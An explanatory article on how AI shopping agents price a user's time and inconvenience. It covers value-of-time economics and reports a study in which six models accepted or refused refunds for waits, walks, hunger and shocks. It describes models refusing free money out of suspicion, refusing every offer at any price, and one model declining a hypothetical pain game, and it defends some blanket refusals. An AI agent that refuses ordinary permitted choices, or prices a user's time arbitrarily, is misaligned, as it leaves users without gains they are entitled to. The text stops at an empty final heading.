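# How AI Agents Value a User's Time and Inconvenience in Everyday Purchases

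## What it means to put a price on someone's time and trouble

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) that makes or carries out a decision for a user, usually a purchase or a booking. Many of these decisions trade money against time or comfort. The cheaper flight leaves at five in the morning, the refundable room costs more, and faster delivery costs extra. Whoever chooses puts a price on the user's time or trouble, even if nobody mentions one. Economists have studied the value of people's non-working hours since the 1960s, but researchers began asking the same question about language models only a few years ago. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that shopping agents could steer $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce worldwide by 2030.

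Suppose a hairdresser offers a customer $10 off if she will wait from six o'clock until seven, and she has left the decision to her agent. Accepting implies that her hour is worth $10 or less, and refusing implies that it is worth more. Unless the agent asks her, it has to put some price on the hour, though a single answer gives only an upper or lower bound. An experimenter who repeats the question with offers of $2, $5, $20 and so on can usually find roughly where the agent switches from refusing to accepting. Reusens and colleagues note that researchers have tested several models with refund offers of this kind.

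### Accepting money and paying it

The hairdresser's offer tests the customer's willingness to accept, which is the least money for which someone will put up with a burden. Suppose instead that the customer has a seven o'clock appointment and could pay $10 extra to move it to six. That offer tests her willingness to pay, which is the most money someone will give up to gain a benefit or avoid a burden. Both offers concern the same hour, and standard economic theory predicts that the two sums will be equal.

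People ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it (the endowment effect). *Comparing value of travel time and value of travel time saving* (Yu and He, 2022) gives the usual explanation, which is that people judge an outcome against a reference point, typically what they already have or expect, and a loss from that point weighs more with them than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). In one experiment the paper describes, researchers gave students sweets or cups and let them trade, and most students kept what they had. The customer with the six o'clock appointment already has her free hour, so the discount has to be large enough for her to give it up.

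The size of the gap is less certain for time. Yu and He report a Swedish study of travel choices in which willingness to accept was 1.5 to 2 times willingness to pay. On those figures, someone who would pay $10 to save an hour might want $15 to $20 to give one up. They also mention auction experiments in which the gap may disappear as bidding continues, which suggests that inexperience with the trade causes some of it. Other researchers in their review would value travel time at the geometric mean of the two sums, which is about $14 for $10 and $20.

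The gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay matters when interpreting experiments on agents, because a refund for waiting measures the first and a surcharge for fast delivery measures the second. A model that requires $15 to wait an hour but pays only $10 to save one may be showing the same inconsistency that people do. Reusens and colleagues report that language models also show loss aversion, to a degree that varies by model. It is less clear whether an agent should reproduce the gap. A user who would really feel the loss of an hour has reason to want it reproduced, while a user who considers her reluctance to give up the hour a bias might prefer an agent without it.

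### An hour lost and a reward delayed

The value of time is easy to confuse with time discounting, another economic concept that involves waiting. The value of time is the money treated as equal to one hour of a person's time, so it covers what she loses by sitting in a waiting room when she could be doing something else. Time discounting is how much less a reward is worth because it comes later, whatever she does in the meantime. The same person can therefore be very patient about receiving money later and still hate waiting in queues.

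Transport planners need both and handle them in separate steps. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a training presentation from the US Department of Transportation, works through a railway crossing that holds up 1,000 cars a day for two minutes each. The planner first prices the delay:

(2/60) hours × 1,000 cars × 1.52 people per car × $21.80 per person-hour × 365 days = $403,155 a year

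The planner then discounts the savings at 7 percent a year, counted from 2024. A saving in 2028 enters the total at $403,155 / 1.07⁴, or about $307,600, and the same saving in 2037 at about $167,300, even though drivers lose as much at the barrier in both years. The department's earlier guidance, USDOT (2024), prescribed a discount rate of 3.1 percent. The rate rose to 7 percent in 2025, when the government reinstated an old budget circular, although the experience of waiting at a level crossing had not changed.

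Studies of time discounting in language models have measured how patient the models are about rewards. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum later, and found both less patient than people. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, expressed the patience of later models as the yearly interest rate that best explained their choices. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether instructions could push models towards sooner or later rewards. In these scenarios, people are free to do other things while they wait for a reward, so the answers can be used to estimate an interest rate but not the price of an hour of someone's time.

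One cannot convert the interest rate into a price for someone's time either. At 7 percent a year, a $50 refund that arrives an hour late loses about four hundredths of a cent. Even at 200 percent, the steepest rate in Goli and Singh's design, it loses well under one cent. Discounting leaves out almost everything that makes an hour's wait unpleasant. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models what a user in each of 193 countries should accept for an hour's delay, and compared the answers with national patience scores from research on people. In every model, the scores accounted for less than 30 percent of the variation between countries, and average income accounted for more. This is not a clean test, because it compares people's patience with models' prices, but it does not support using one as a stand-in for the other.

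### How economists price an hour

The oldest measure of the value of a person's time is her wage. Someone who waits for an hour could have spent it earning, so the hour's opportunity cost (the value of what she gives up) is her hourly wage. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) reports that economists relied on this approximation for roughly a century. Wages still suit working time. Britain's Department for Transport, for example, recommends using industry costs and wage statistics to estimate the value of an hour of a goods van's working use.

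Wages are a more doubtful measure of the value of free time, such as a Saturday afternoon. Few people can sell a spare hour at their usual rate, and a retired person has no wage at all, though her time is surely worth something to her. Officials have often dealt with this by using a fraction of the wage. An older federal schedule, USDOT's *VOT Guidance Revision 1*, set the value of local personal travel at 50 percent of earnings, personal travel between cities at 70 percent and business travel at 100 percent. If a project affected only the time spent walking to a stop, waiting or transferring, that time counted at the full wage. For someone who earns $30 an hour, an hour on the local bus would count as $15 and an hour at the bus stop as $30.

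Surveys can estimate the value of people's time without using their wages. A researcher describes two trips, such as one of 40 minutes for $3 and one of 25 minutes for $6, and asks which the respondent would take. Anyone who picks the faster trip would pay at least $3 to save 15 minutes, or $12 an hour. The researcher can vary the times and prices and ask about services that do not exist yet. The weakness is that respondents don't actually pay the fare or spend the time travelling.

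Observed choices have real consequences for the chooser, but ordinary markets make them hard to interpret. On a ride-hailing app, the price and the wait both change with demand, so it is hard to tell which one deterred a customer. To separate the two effects, Goldszmidt and colleagues used field experiments at Lyft, which randomly varied the prices and waiting times customers saw before deciding whether to request a car. The experiments ran in 2015–16 and again in 2017, and some customers faced waits at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds longer than they otherwise would have. The data cover 14.8 million sessions by 3.7 million customers in 13 American cities.

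Lyft customers valued their time at an estimated $19.38 an hour in 2015 dollars, about 75 percent of the mean after-tax wage. Federal rules of thumb at the time implied at most $14.20. The estimate can be roughly reproduced from the average wait of 3.08 minutes and average price of $13.83 reported in UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*. A wait 1 percent (1.85 seconds) longer reduced demand by about 0.043 percent, and a price 1 percent higher reduced it by about 0.59 percent. The longer wait therefore had the same effect as a price increase of 0.043/0.59 = 0.073 percent, or about one cent. One cent for 1.85 seconds is between $19 and $20 an hour.

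The current federal figure is the $21.80 an hour used in the railway example. It is in 2024 dollars, so comparing it with the Lyft estimate requires adjusting for inflation. A comparison table from California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), labels that figure as local personal travel and gives $28.20 for personal travel between cities. USDOT doubles the personal rate for time spent waiting, walking, cycling, changing vehicles or standing in a crowded vehicle, which brings the local figure to $43.60 an hour.

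The official rule and the field experiment differ on waiting. Goldszmidt and colleagues assume that passengers would pay as much to avoid a minute waiting for the car as a minute riding in it, and they acknowledge that no experiment has tested this. Many of their customers could answer email or finish getting dressed while the car was on its way, so they say their figure may be a lower bound for less comfortable waits. The experiment also priced waits of minutes rather than a whole hour, and the value per hour rose with the length of the wait. For an average American asked to wait an hour, $20 to $45 seems a fair human benchmark, though perhaps a low one for a refund, because the official figures value time saved and people ask more for time lost.

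Averages of this kind hide differences between times and places. The Lyft estimate was 50 percent higher at commuting times than off-peak, 20 percent higher in central business districts than in suburbs and 10 percent higher on weekdays than at weekends.

Economists say that surveys collect stated preferences, meaning what people say they value or would choose. Revealed preferences are the values implied by people's actual choices, and the Lyft data are purely of this kind. Many studies use both; Yu and He gave 409 residents of Guangzhou a questionnaire that combined them. The boundary is less clear for language models. An agent that clicks the button on a shopping site has made a choice, while a model that answers "yes" to an imaginary refund has only said what it would choose. Yet researchers often call answers to imaginary choices revealed preferences too, as Mazyaki and colleagues do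 with their questions about sooner and later rewards. They usually mean to distinguish these answers from what a model says when asked outright what matters to it.

### From scattered choices to a single price

Neither people nor models switch cleanly from refusing to accepting at one exact sum. The same model may refuse $6, accept $5 when the question comes up again, and accept almost anything over $10. Economists allow for this by splitting the worth of an option, its utility, into a systematic part V, which depends on things such as price and delay, and a random part ε that covers everything the analyst cannot see:

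U = V + ε

The chooser takes the option with the higher U. The logit model assumes a particular distribution for ε, which lets it convert the difference in V between two options into a probability of choosing each. If ΔV is the V of accepting minus the V of refusing, the probability of accepting is 1/(1 + exp(−ΔV)). A difference of zero gives a probability of one half, a large positive difference gives nearly one, and a large negative difference gives nearly zero.

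For a refund of y euros in return for a fixed wait, a researcher might let the difference depend on the logarithm of the offer:

P(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + b ln y)))

Suppose the best fit to a model's answers is a = −3 and b = 2. The model is equally likely to accept and to refuse when the exponent, −3 + 2 ln y, is zero, which gives y = exp(1.5), or about €4.48. This offer is the indifference point. In experiments on agents, it serves as the price of inconvenience, the payment at which a model accepts a given inconvenience for the user, such as a long walk or a missed meal, half the time.

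The indifference point depends only on the ratio of a to b. A second model with a = −6 and b = 4 has the same one, but behaves quite differently around it:

| Offer | P(accept), a = −3, b = 2 | P(accept), a = −6, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| €2 | 17% | 4% |
| €4.48 | 50% | 50% |
| €10 | 83% | 96% |
| €20 | 95% | 99.7% |

Both models price the wait at €4.48, but the first would turn down a €10 refund about one time in six, and the second about one time in twenty-five. The price alone doesn't show this difference. The formula's result also means little in some cases. If b is close to zero, the model hardly responds to money. If the model accepts every offer in the experiment, the data show only that its price is below the lowest offer.

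The logit model also works when two options differ in both time and money, as two deliveries or two train journeys do. If each extra minute lowers an option's V by 0.06 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.30, a minute lowers V as much as 0.06/0.30 = $0.20 does. The implied value of time is therefore $0.20 a minute, or $12 an hour. At that value, a chooser is indifferent between a fast train and one that takes 30 minutes longer but costs $6 less, because the slow train loses 30 × 0.06 = 1.8 for time and gains 6 × 0.30 = 1.8 for price. If the slow train costs $8 less, its V is 0.6 higher than the fast train's, and the probability of choosing it rises to about 65 percent. If it costs only $3 less, its V is 0.9 lower, and the probability drops to about 29 percent.

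Doubling both weights would make the choices more decisive without changing the $12 figure. That figure assumes that the sixtieth minute of a wait matters no more than the first, which the Lyft results contradict, and that the same two weights apply to everyone in the data. Economists relax the second assumption with variants such as the mixed logit model, which lets the weights differ between choosers.

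### Deciding for someone else

When an AI agent shops for a user, the one choosing is no longer the one who waits. Reusens and colleagues describe this as a principal-agent problem, economists' term for a situation in which one party (the principal) hands a decision to another (the agent) who knows less about what the principal wants or has other aims. Here the user is the principal. The language model does not observe her preferences, so it has to infer them from her instructions, earlier conversation, her past behaviour and any information it has about her age, income or country. Its developers' design choices also affect what it does, and these can conflict with what a particular user would want.

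The textbook agent is a manager or salesman with his own interests, and much of the theory concerns how to pay him so that he acts in the principal's interests. An AI agent that books haircuts can do harm without having any interests. Suppose a customer would want $30 to give up an hour, but the model's indifference point is $12. For simplicity, assume the model accepts every offer above $12 and refuses every offer below it. The customer would agree with its decisions to refuse $10 and accept $40. But it would also accept $15, leaving her $15 worse off by her own valuation. If another customer would wait an hour for $5, the same model would refuse a $10 offer on his behalf, and he would miss a $5 gain.

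The agent's error therefore does harm only when an offer falls between the user's price and the agent's. An agent with a badly wrong price may do no harm for months if every offer is very good or very poor, and its user could not detect the error from its record. A small error can do more total harm if many offers fall near the price. A developer cannot solve the problem by finding the right average, because the two customers here need different answers to the same $10 offer. Reusens and colleagues cite early evidence that models' choices vary less than people's, which is a problem for users whose time differs in value as much as that of Lyft's passengers.

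## Waiting, walking, hunger and pain: what six models charged

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) at the University of Antwerp tested six language models with offers much like the hairdresser's refund. Each model had to decide on a user's behalf whether to take money in return for waiting, walking, going hungry or feeling pain. The researchers wanted to know the least money each model would accept, and whether its answers were consistent enough for a user to rely on.

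The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. *Communications of the ACM* published the paper in September 2026, but the preprint dates from June 2025 and its prices come from 2024 models. In later work from the same group, He and colleagues applied the method to newer models, whose prices for an hour also differ.

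### The four offers

In the waiting scenario, the user has just arrived for a prepaid appointment and gets a notification offering a partial refund for accepting a delay. The user has nothing else planned that day and would sit in a waiting room with a bathroom and snacks. In the walking scenario, the appointment moves to a cheaper place elsewhere in the city, which the user can reach only on foot. In the food scenario, the user is at home with a delivery on its way and can earn money by letting it come later. There is no food in the house and the shops are shut until the next day, but the user is in no danger, according to the prompt.

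The pain scenario offers payment for an electric shock in a social science experiment. The strength of the shock runs from 0, which the user cannot feel, to 100, the strongest the user is willing to take. Cedro and colleagues included it as an extreme case to compare with the everyday ones.

Each prompt states an offer, such as 10.50 euros for waiting 60 minutes, and tells the model to decide for the user and answer only "Yes" or "No". The model can't first ask what the hour is worth to the user, as a sensible human assistant probably would, so the experiment measures the price it uses by default when it knows almost nothing about the person. A deployed agent that is free to ask might do better, and Cedro and colleagues suggest short follow-up questions as one remedy. The answers are also only stated preferences about an imaginary user.

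### From answers to prices

Cedro and colleagues first put many combinations of inconvenience and reward to each model, five times each. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to 1, so the same question could get different answers. The share of yeses estimates the probability of accepting. The estimate is rough, because a model equally likely to accept or refuse will give the same answer all five times about once in 16 tries, so a single odd result means little. Most of the models switched quite sharply from refusing to accepting as the money rose, which makes their prices fairly easy to locate.

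To calculate a price, the researchers held the inconvenience fixed, for example at an hour's wait, and varied only the money. They used 100 offers from €0.10 to €1,000, each about 10 percent larger than the one before. They ran each offer five times, so each price is based on roughly 500 answers. They then fitted a logit model to these answers and took the indifference point as the price of inconvenience.

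They also used bootstrapping to check how much each price depended on chance. This method draws a new set of answers at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. The spread of the results after 2,000 rounds indicates how precise the estimate is. For Claude's hour of waiting, the average was €11.09 and the standard deviation €0.70. The standard deviation covers only chance variation in the answers to one exact prompt, and rewording the prompt changed many prices much more.

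The 50 percent threshold came from research on a different question. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The models were told to get as many points as possible, but choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". The researchers varied the intensity of the pain to find the level at which a model became as likely to give up the third point as to take it. The Antwerp group applied the same threshold to money. It works only if acceptance rises steadily with the offer, which it did not do for some of the models.

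### The price of an hour in a waiting room

The table lists each model's prices, starting with the model that charged least for an hour's wait.

| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60-minute wait for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
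| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Claude's price for an hour in the waiting room is about 55 times Gemini's. If a clinic offered €3 for the hour, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek would usually accept and the other three would usually refuse. All six read the same description of the same user, so the differences between their prices cannot reflect anything about that user, and most of the prices are wrong for any given person.

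It is harder to say which of the six prices are mistaken, because Cedro and colleagues did not ask any people the same question. All six fall below the $20 to $45 that American transport research suggests for an hour's wait, but that research mostly concerns people who are trying to get somewhere. The user in the prompt has a free day, a seat and something to eat. A student with an empty afternoon might happily wait an hour for €5, and the user could be such a student, so GPT-4o's €5.32 is not obviously a mistake. Gemini's 20 cents is much harder to defend, since few people who pay for appointments would give up an hour for it.

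The preprint also averages the prices across models, and some of these averages mean very little. Mixtral refused every offer for the electric shock, so it has no price, and the reported average of €192.96 is reached only by counting its refusals as exactly €1,000, the highest offer. Had the offers gone up to €10,000 and Mixtral refused those too, the same method would have given about €1,693. Without Mixtral the average is €31.55, nearly all of it due to GPT-4o, and the remaining four models average €2.26. Mixtral's own average across the four scenarios, €252.72, also counts its refusals as €1,000.

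Cedro and colleagues also rank the models within each scenario, which avoids the problem. Overall, Llama and Gemini put the lowest prices on the user's inconvenience, and GPT-4o and Claude the highest. The preprint calls the models with low prices "greedy", a slightly odd word for an assistant that prices an hour of its user's time at 20 cents.

### Walking to another address

Walking 5 km takes an hour at an ordinary pace, so one might expect a model to charge about as much for the walk as for an hour's wait. Cedro and colleagues report that all the models except GPT-4o do. GPT-4o does have the widest gap in euros, about €17, but it charges only about four times as much for the walk as for the wait, while Gemini charges nearly 13 times as much. Gemini's two prices are close in euros only because both are small.

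Llama and DeepSeek charge roughly twice as much for walking as for waiting. Claude charges a little less for walking, and Mixtral charges about a third as much. The US Department of Transportation's guidance gives walking and waiting time the same value, but it is meant for short walks to a stop or station. The walk here takes an hour and leaves the user 5 km from the original address. The prompt also describes physical exertion as the main inconvenience.

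How much the exertion matters depends on facts the prompt leaves out, such as age, health and weather. Someone who walks for pleasure would take the refund, while someone with a bad knee would want far more than €2.57 or would not go at all. Without those facts, a price for the walk is a guess about an average person and a poor reason to send a particular person across town.

### Waiting for dinner

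Five models charge more for an hour's wait for food than for an hour's wait for an appointment. The ratio is about 3 for DeepSeek, between 4 and 5 for Llama, GPT-4o and Claude, and nearly 11 for Gemini. Cedro and colleagues suggest that the models add a separate penalty for hunger. This is the most orderly pattern in the table, and it is in the direction most people would expect.

The comparison does not isolate hunger, though, because the prompts differ in other ways. The waiting room has snacks, whereas the food prompt mentions an empty kitchen and closed shops. That description may sound more serious than an hour of hunger usually is, and the models may be responding to the tone. On the other hand, a person waiting at home can work or watch a film, which should lower the amount charged for the hour. A third prompt, in which someone who has just eaten waits at home for a parcel, would help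 separate these effects.

Mixtral is again the exception: it required €7.95 for an hour in the waiting room but accepted almost any sum for an hour without food. Probably few users have preferences that would justify both answers.

### Electric shocks and refusals at any price

For a shock at half the user's tolerance, four of the models accepted between €1 and €5. GPT-4o required almost €150, but this is one of the least certain figures in the table, with a standard deviation of about €30. Gemini's answers in the pain scenario were noisy, so its €1.86 is less reliable than its other prices.

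DeepSeek and Claude charged less for the shock than for the hour in the waiting room. A shock is over in a moment, and some people would no doubt prefer it to the wait. Llama and DeepSeek charged about €1 for any shock below roughly 67 percent of the maximum. This is harder to accept, because a user might reasonably want more for a shock at 60 percent than for one at 10 percent.

Mixtral turned down €1,000 even when accepting it meant a shock at only 10 percent of the user's tolerance. Keeling and colleagues had found similar behaviour in their game. All nine of their models took the full three points in all 50 runs when no pain or pleasure was involved. When the third point came with pain, graded from 1 to 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ took the point when the pain was mild but not when it was severe. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each step up the scale multiplied the odds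 of taking the point by 0.06. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level.

Keeling and colleagues attribute this blanket avoidance to safety training, in which developers teach a model not to encourage anything harmful. Some of the replies support this explanation. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, sometimes refused to play, saying it would not engage with "acts involving self-harm or pain, even hypothetically". It refused in about three-quarters of the runs where the pain was "extremely intense" and hardly ever where it was milder. So a model that avoids pain at every level can still respond to its intensity.

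Seven of the nine models gave up points more readily to avoid pain than to gain pleasure. In a second version of the game, choosing 2 brought a pleasant feeling but meant giving up a point. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always took the point. Keeling and colleagues suspect this is because developers also train models to pursue the goal a user sets, and the stated goal was points.

The same explanation might cover Mixtral's refusals, though nobody has tested it. If it does, "over €1,000" is misleading, because the model is following a rule against pain and would refuse at any price. Such a rule is defensible in an assistant, just as a human secretary could reasonably turn down electric shocks on an employer's behalf without asking about the fee. By that standard, the models that accept pain on a user's behalf for a euro are more worrying than Mixtral.

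Keeling and colleagues wanted to know whether language models might themselves feel anything. They borrowed the idea for their game from animal research, where an animal's willingness to endure harsher temperatures for better food is some evidence that it feels discomfort. They warn that the game cannot settle the question for language models. The Antwerp experiment does not address that question because the pain in it is the user's.

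### Five hours for a euro

The lowest prices appeared with longer waits. According to the preprint's results section, Llama and Gemini both accepted delays of up to five hours for about €1. The abstract instead gives €1 for ten hours, without naming a model. The five-hour figure is safer because it is tied to specific models and matches Gemini's price of 20 cents for a single hour. Either wait would take up much of the user's day, so the discrepancy hardly matters to them.

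Llama behaved more strangely than Gemini, requiring €0.96 for a one-hour wait and only about €1 for a five-hour wait. Its €0.96 therefore can't be used as an hourly rate for longer waits. Lyft's customers, by contrast, put a higher price per hour on longer waits.

Llama may have been responding to whether the number of euros was zero. The prompt writes each offer as a number of euros and a number of cents, so 91 cents appears as "0 euros and 91 cents". The next offer up is €1. A model that refused every offer with zero euros and accepted the rest would switch between those two offers, and its estimated price would be about 96 cents. This conjecture would explain why Llama's prices for very different delays were nearly the same, but not why it required more for the walk and for the food.

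Mixtral made the opposite mistake. It would send the user on a 5 km walk for €2.84 but refused €1,000 for a 10 km walk. Hardly anyone would want 350 times as much for a walk twice as long, though many people would want more than double, particularly if they are not used to walking that far.

### Refusals at round sums

Some models rejected offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting sums just above and below them. DeepSeek did this in the waiting scenario and Llama in the food scenario. Such a model might accept €9.12 or €10.96 for a delay but refuse €10. The refusals occurred across delays of different lengths, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in the five random draws.

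No sensible view of the user's time could explain this pattern, and neither does caution about generous offers, since a cautious model would also refuse €10.96. Cedro and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. The format of the offers may again be the cause. The offers were spaced on a logarithmic scale, so hardly any above one euro were whole numbers of euros, apart from the powers of ten. The models may therefore have been reacting to the unusual phrase "and 0 cents" rather than to the number ten. Testing offers of 9 or 12 euros and 0 cents would show which it was. Mixtral's refusal of €1,000 for the long walk might have the same cause.

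Keeling and colleagues found a similar break in Command R+. In a version of their game that described the pain in words, the model gave up the third point more often as the pain rose to "extremely intense", but went back to taking it when the pain was "excruciating". They think the model failed to register where "excruciating" ranked on the scale.

Round sums make up a tiny share of the experiment's offers but a large share of real ones, since businesses give €10 vouchers far more often than €9.12 refunds. A fault that appears only at round sums could therefore harm users more than its rarity in the data suggests.

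### Turning down free money

Cedro and colleagues also made offers that involved no inconvenience, such as a refund for waiting 0 minutes. A user loses nothing by accepting these, but every model refused or undervalued them in at least one scenario, even though it would have accepted similar sums for a real delay. In the preprint's most extreme example, a model refused €1,000 for no wait. When the researchers asked why, the models often answered that receiving money for nothing was suspicious.

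People do something similar. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. In one, a stranger offered leftover cookies to 182 people. When he offered only the cookie, 39.4 percent ate one, compared with 20.5 percent when he also offered to pay them $2 for eating it. In imaginary scenarios, an added offer of $100 made people less willing to eat a stranger's ice cream, accept a lift home from the airport or let a visitor into their building. Participants wrote that the ice cream might be poisoned, the driver might be a kidnapper and the visitor might be a burglar.

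Vonasch and colleagues call these imagined drawbacks phantom costs. In their account, people become suspicious when they expect the other side to look after its own interests, the offer seems to go against those interests, and nothing else explains why. Refusing can then be rational, because an extra dollar makes the deal worse if it seems to come with two dollars' worth of hidden trouble.

A clinic that pays a customer €1,000 for nothing meets all of these conditions, so the models' refusals look quite human. But there are reasons to doubt that they have the same cause as human refusals. A model's explanation of an answer it has already given is weak evidence of how it arrived at that answer. The prompt is also incoherent when the wait is zero, because it describes a refund for delaying the appointment and then proposes no delay. And well-founded suspicion should persist when models reason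 in writing before answering, but when the researchers had them do this, refusals became rarer in most models and disappeared in DeepSeek and GPT-4o.

People who suspect a catch don't always refuse, either. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car listed at $31,500, which a human or robot salesman offered for either $29,900 or $5,000. The $5,000 price made people more suspicious of the car and the deal, but also more likely to say they would buy. For many of them, saving more than $26,000 evidently outweighed the risk of hidden faults. A model that refuses a free €1,000 gives the possible catch more weight than these buyers did, although they too were only answering hypothetical questions.

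An agent that handles real money needs some suspicion, since an unexplained €1,000 may well be the start of a fraud. But it is hard to refuse fraud without also refusing genuine refunds. People manage this partly by looking for a reason. Lebrun and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which participants preferred a $205 plane ticket to a $15 one, but were more willing to take the cheap ticket when the advertisement said the seats were uncomfortable. None of the prompts in *Cash or Comfort?* gives a reason for the free money. If a clinic told the agent that it was refunding every customer after a billing error, a model that had refused because of the risk of a trick should become more willing to accept, while one that had reacted only to the words "0 minutes" might still refuse.

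## How wording, language and written reasoning change the price

All the prices in the previous section come from a single wording of each prompt. To test how much the wording mattered, Cedro and colleagues changed the 60-minute waiting prompt in ten ways that an assistant might encounter in everyday use, then recalculated each model's price for the hour. One version put the request in the first person, two gave the user's gender, three named the type of appointment and three translated the prompt. The last added an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering, which is known as chain of thought.

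| Version of the prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €0.20 | €0.96 | €1.82 | €5.32 | €7.95 | €11.09 |
| First person | €1.19 | €0.92 | €4.41 | €2.49 | €2.93 | €6.74 |
| Female user | €0.30 | €0.96 | about €3.00 | €6.39 | €5.41 | €8.87 |
| Male user | €0.76 | €0.96 | about €2.60 | €6.15 | €8.29 | €8.57 |
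| Doctor (GP) | €0.24 | €0.96 | about €3.90 | €5.82 | €31.98 | €7.95 |
| Lawyer | €0.10 | €0.96 | €3.36 | €8.90 | €2.10 | €12.60 |
| Hairdresser | €0.10 | €0.96 | about €2.10 | €6.88 | €5.70 | €6.51 |
| French | €0.37 | €6.14 | €3.95 | €7.40 | €90.32 | €16.34 |
| Dutch | €0.52 | €1.72 | €2.59 | €10.88 | over €1,000 | €29.99 |
| Chinese | €0.70 | over €1,000 | €4.26 | €4.76 | over €1,000 | €5.94 |
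| Chain of thought | under €0.10 | €0.92 | €1.51 | €3.23 | €0.55 | €10.50 |

(DeepSeek's approximate prices follow from the averages in the preprint.)

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. For example, GPT-4o's price rises by 50 cents when the appointment is with a doctor, but the two estimates have standard deviations of about 30 and 40 cents. The larger differences are well beyond what chance would produce.

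A change in price is sometimes justified. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) calls a model stable if its choices don't depend on details that leave the task the same, such as phrasing or the order of the options, and consistent if it behaves alike across larger changes of context. Stability is nearly always desirable, but consistency may not be, because different situations can call for different choices. A good human assistant would want to know that the appointment was with a doctor, but would give the same answer whether the question came in Dutch or in English.

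### The type of appointment

DeepSeek's price for delaying an appointment is highest for a doctor, lower for a lawyer and lowest for a hairdresser. This order is reasonable, since someone who has booked a doctor may be ill or worried and a meeting with a lawyer may involve a deadline, while a haircut can usually wait.

The other models' prices are harder to defend. Mixtral's price for delaying the doctor's appointment is 15 times its price for delaying the lawyer's. GPT-4o's price is slightly lower for the doctor's appointment than for the hairdresser's, and Claude's falls from €11.09 to €7.95 when the unspecified appointment becomes a medical one. These models respond to the type of appointment, which is relevant, but often in a direction few users would choose.

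Llama's price is €0.96 for every type of appointment, so it does not reflect differences a user would care about, such as whether the appointment is with a doctor or a hairdresser. Its prices for longer waits suggest that Llama was responding to whether the offer contained any whole euros, which would explain why the type of appointment made no difference.

### First person and gender

The first-person version opens with "Hi, can you help me make this decision?" and then describes the same appointment. GPT-4o's price drops from €5.32 to €2.49, so it would usually advise a user to take a €4 refund that it would usually refuse on her behalf. Claude's and Mixtral's prices also fall, while DeepSeek's more than doubles and Gemini's rises almost sixfold.

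The models' prices therefore differ much less in the first person. The highest is about seven times the lowest, compared with 55 times in the original. One possible reason is that the new opening also changes the model's role. In the original, the model is an assistant with authority over all of the user's decisions, whereas in the new one the user asks for help with a single decision. That might justify a more tentative answer, but it doesn't change what the hour is worth to the user.

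Mentioning the user's gender changes the price in every model except Llama. In most of these models, the prices for men and women are close, and Cedro and colleagues conclude that mentioning gender matters far more than which gender is mentioned. The evidence for this is strongest in DeepSeek. For GPT-4o and Claude, the shifts from the original price are only about two standard deviations, so chance could account for part of them.

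Gemini values a man's hour at two and a half times a woman's, and Mixtral values it about 50 percent higher. An assistant could ask a woman how much her time is worth to her instead of assigning it a lower value because women earn less on average, even though economists often tie the value of time to wages.

### Dutch, French and Chinese

Translation had the largest effects. French and Dutch raised the price in all six models, and Chinese raised it in four. Claude's price went from €11.09 in English to €29.99 in Dutch. Claude would probably accept €20 for an hour's wait on behalf of a bilingual user who had set it up in English, but refuse if she had set it up in Dutch.

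Llama's price barely changed across the other English versions but rose from €0.96 to over €1,000 in Chinese, so a developer who tested it only in English could have mistaken it for the steadiest of the six models. Mixtral refused every offer in both Dutch and Chinese, which looks more like a failure to handle the question than a high value placed on the user's time.

Cedro and colleagues doubted that living costs explain the price differences between languages, although a model could reasonably infer from the language where the user lives and what things cost there. They noted that Dutch, French and Chinese often produced much higher prices than English without corresponding to a higher cost of living. GPT-4o and Claude fit the explanation best, since their prices are highest in Dutch, then French, then English, and lowest in Chinese. Even so, living costs in the Netherlands or Flanders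 are nowhere near three times those in English-speaking countries. In the other four models, Chinese raised the price, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they inferred that the user lived in China.

Language is a poor guide to living costs. People speak French in both Geneva and Dakar, and a Chinese speaker may live in Amsterdam. An assistant that needs local prices would do better to use the user's location, which the prompt could state in any language.

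### One blank space

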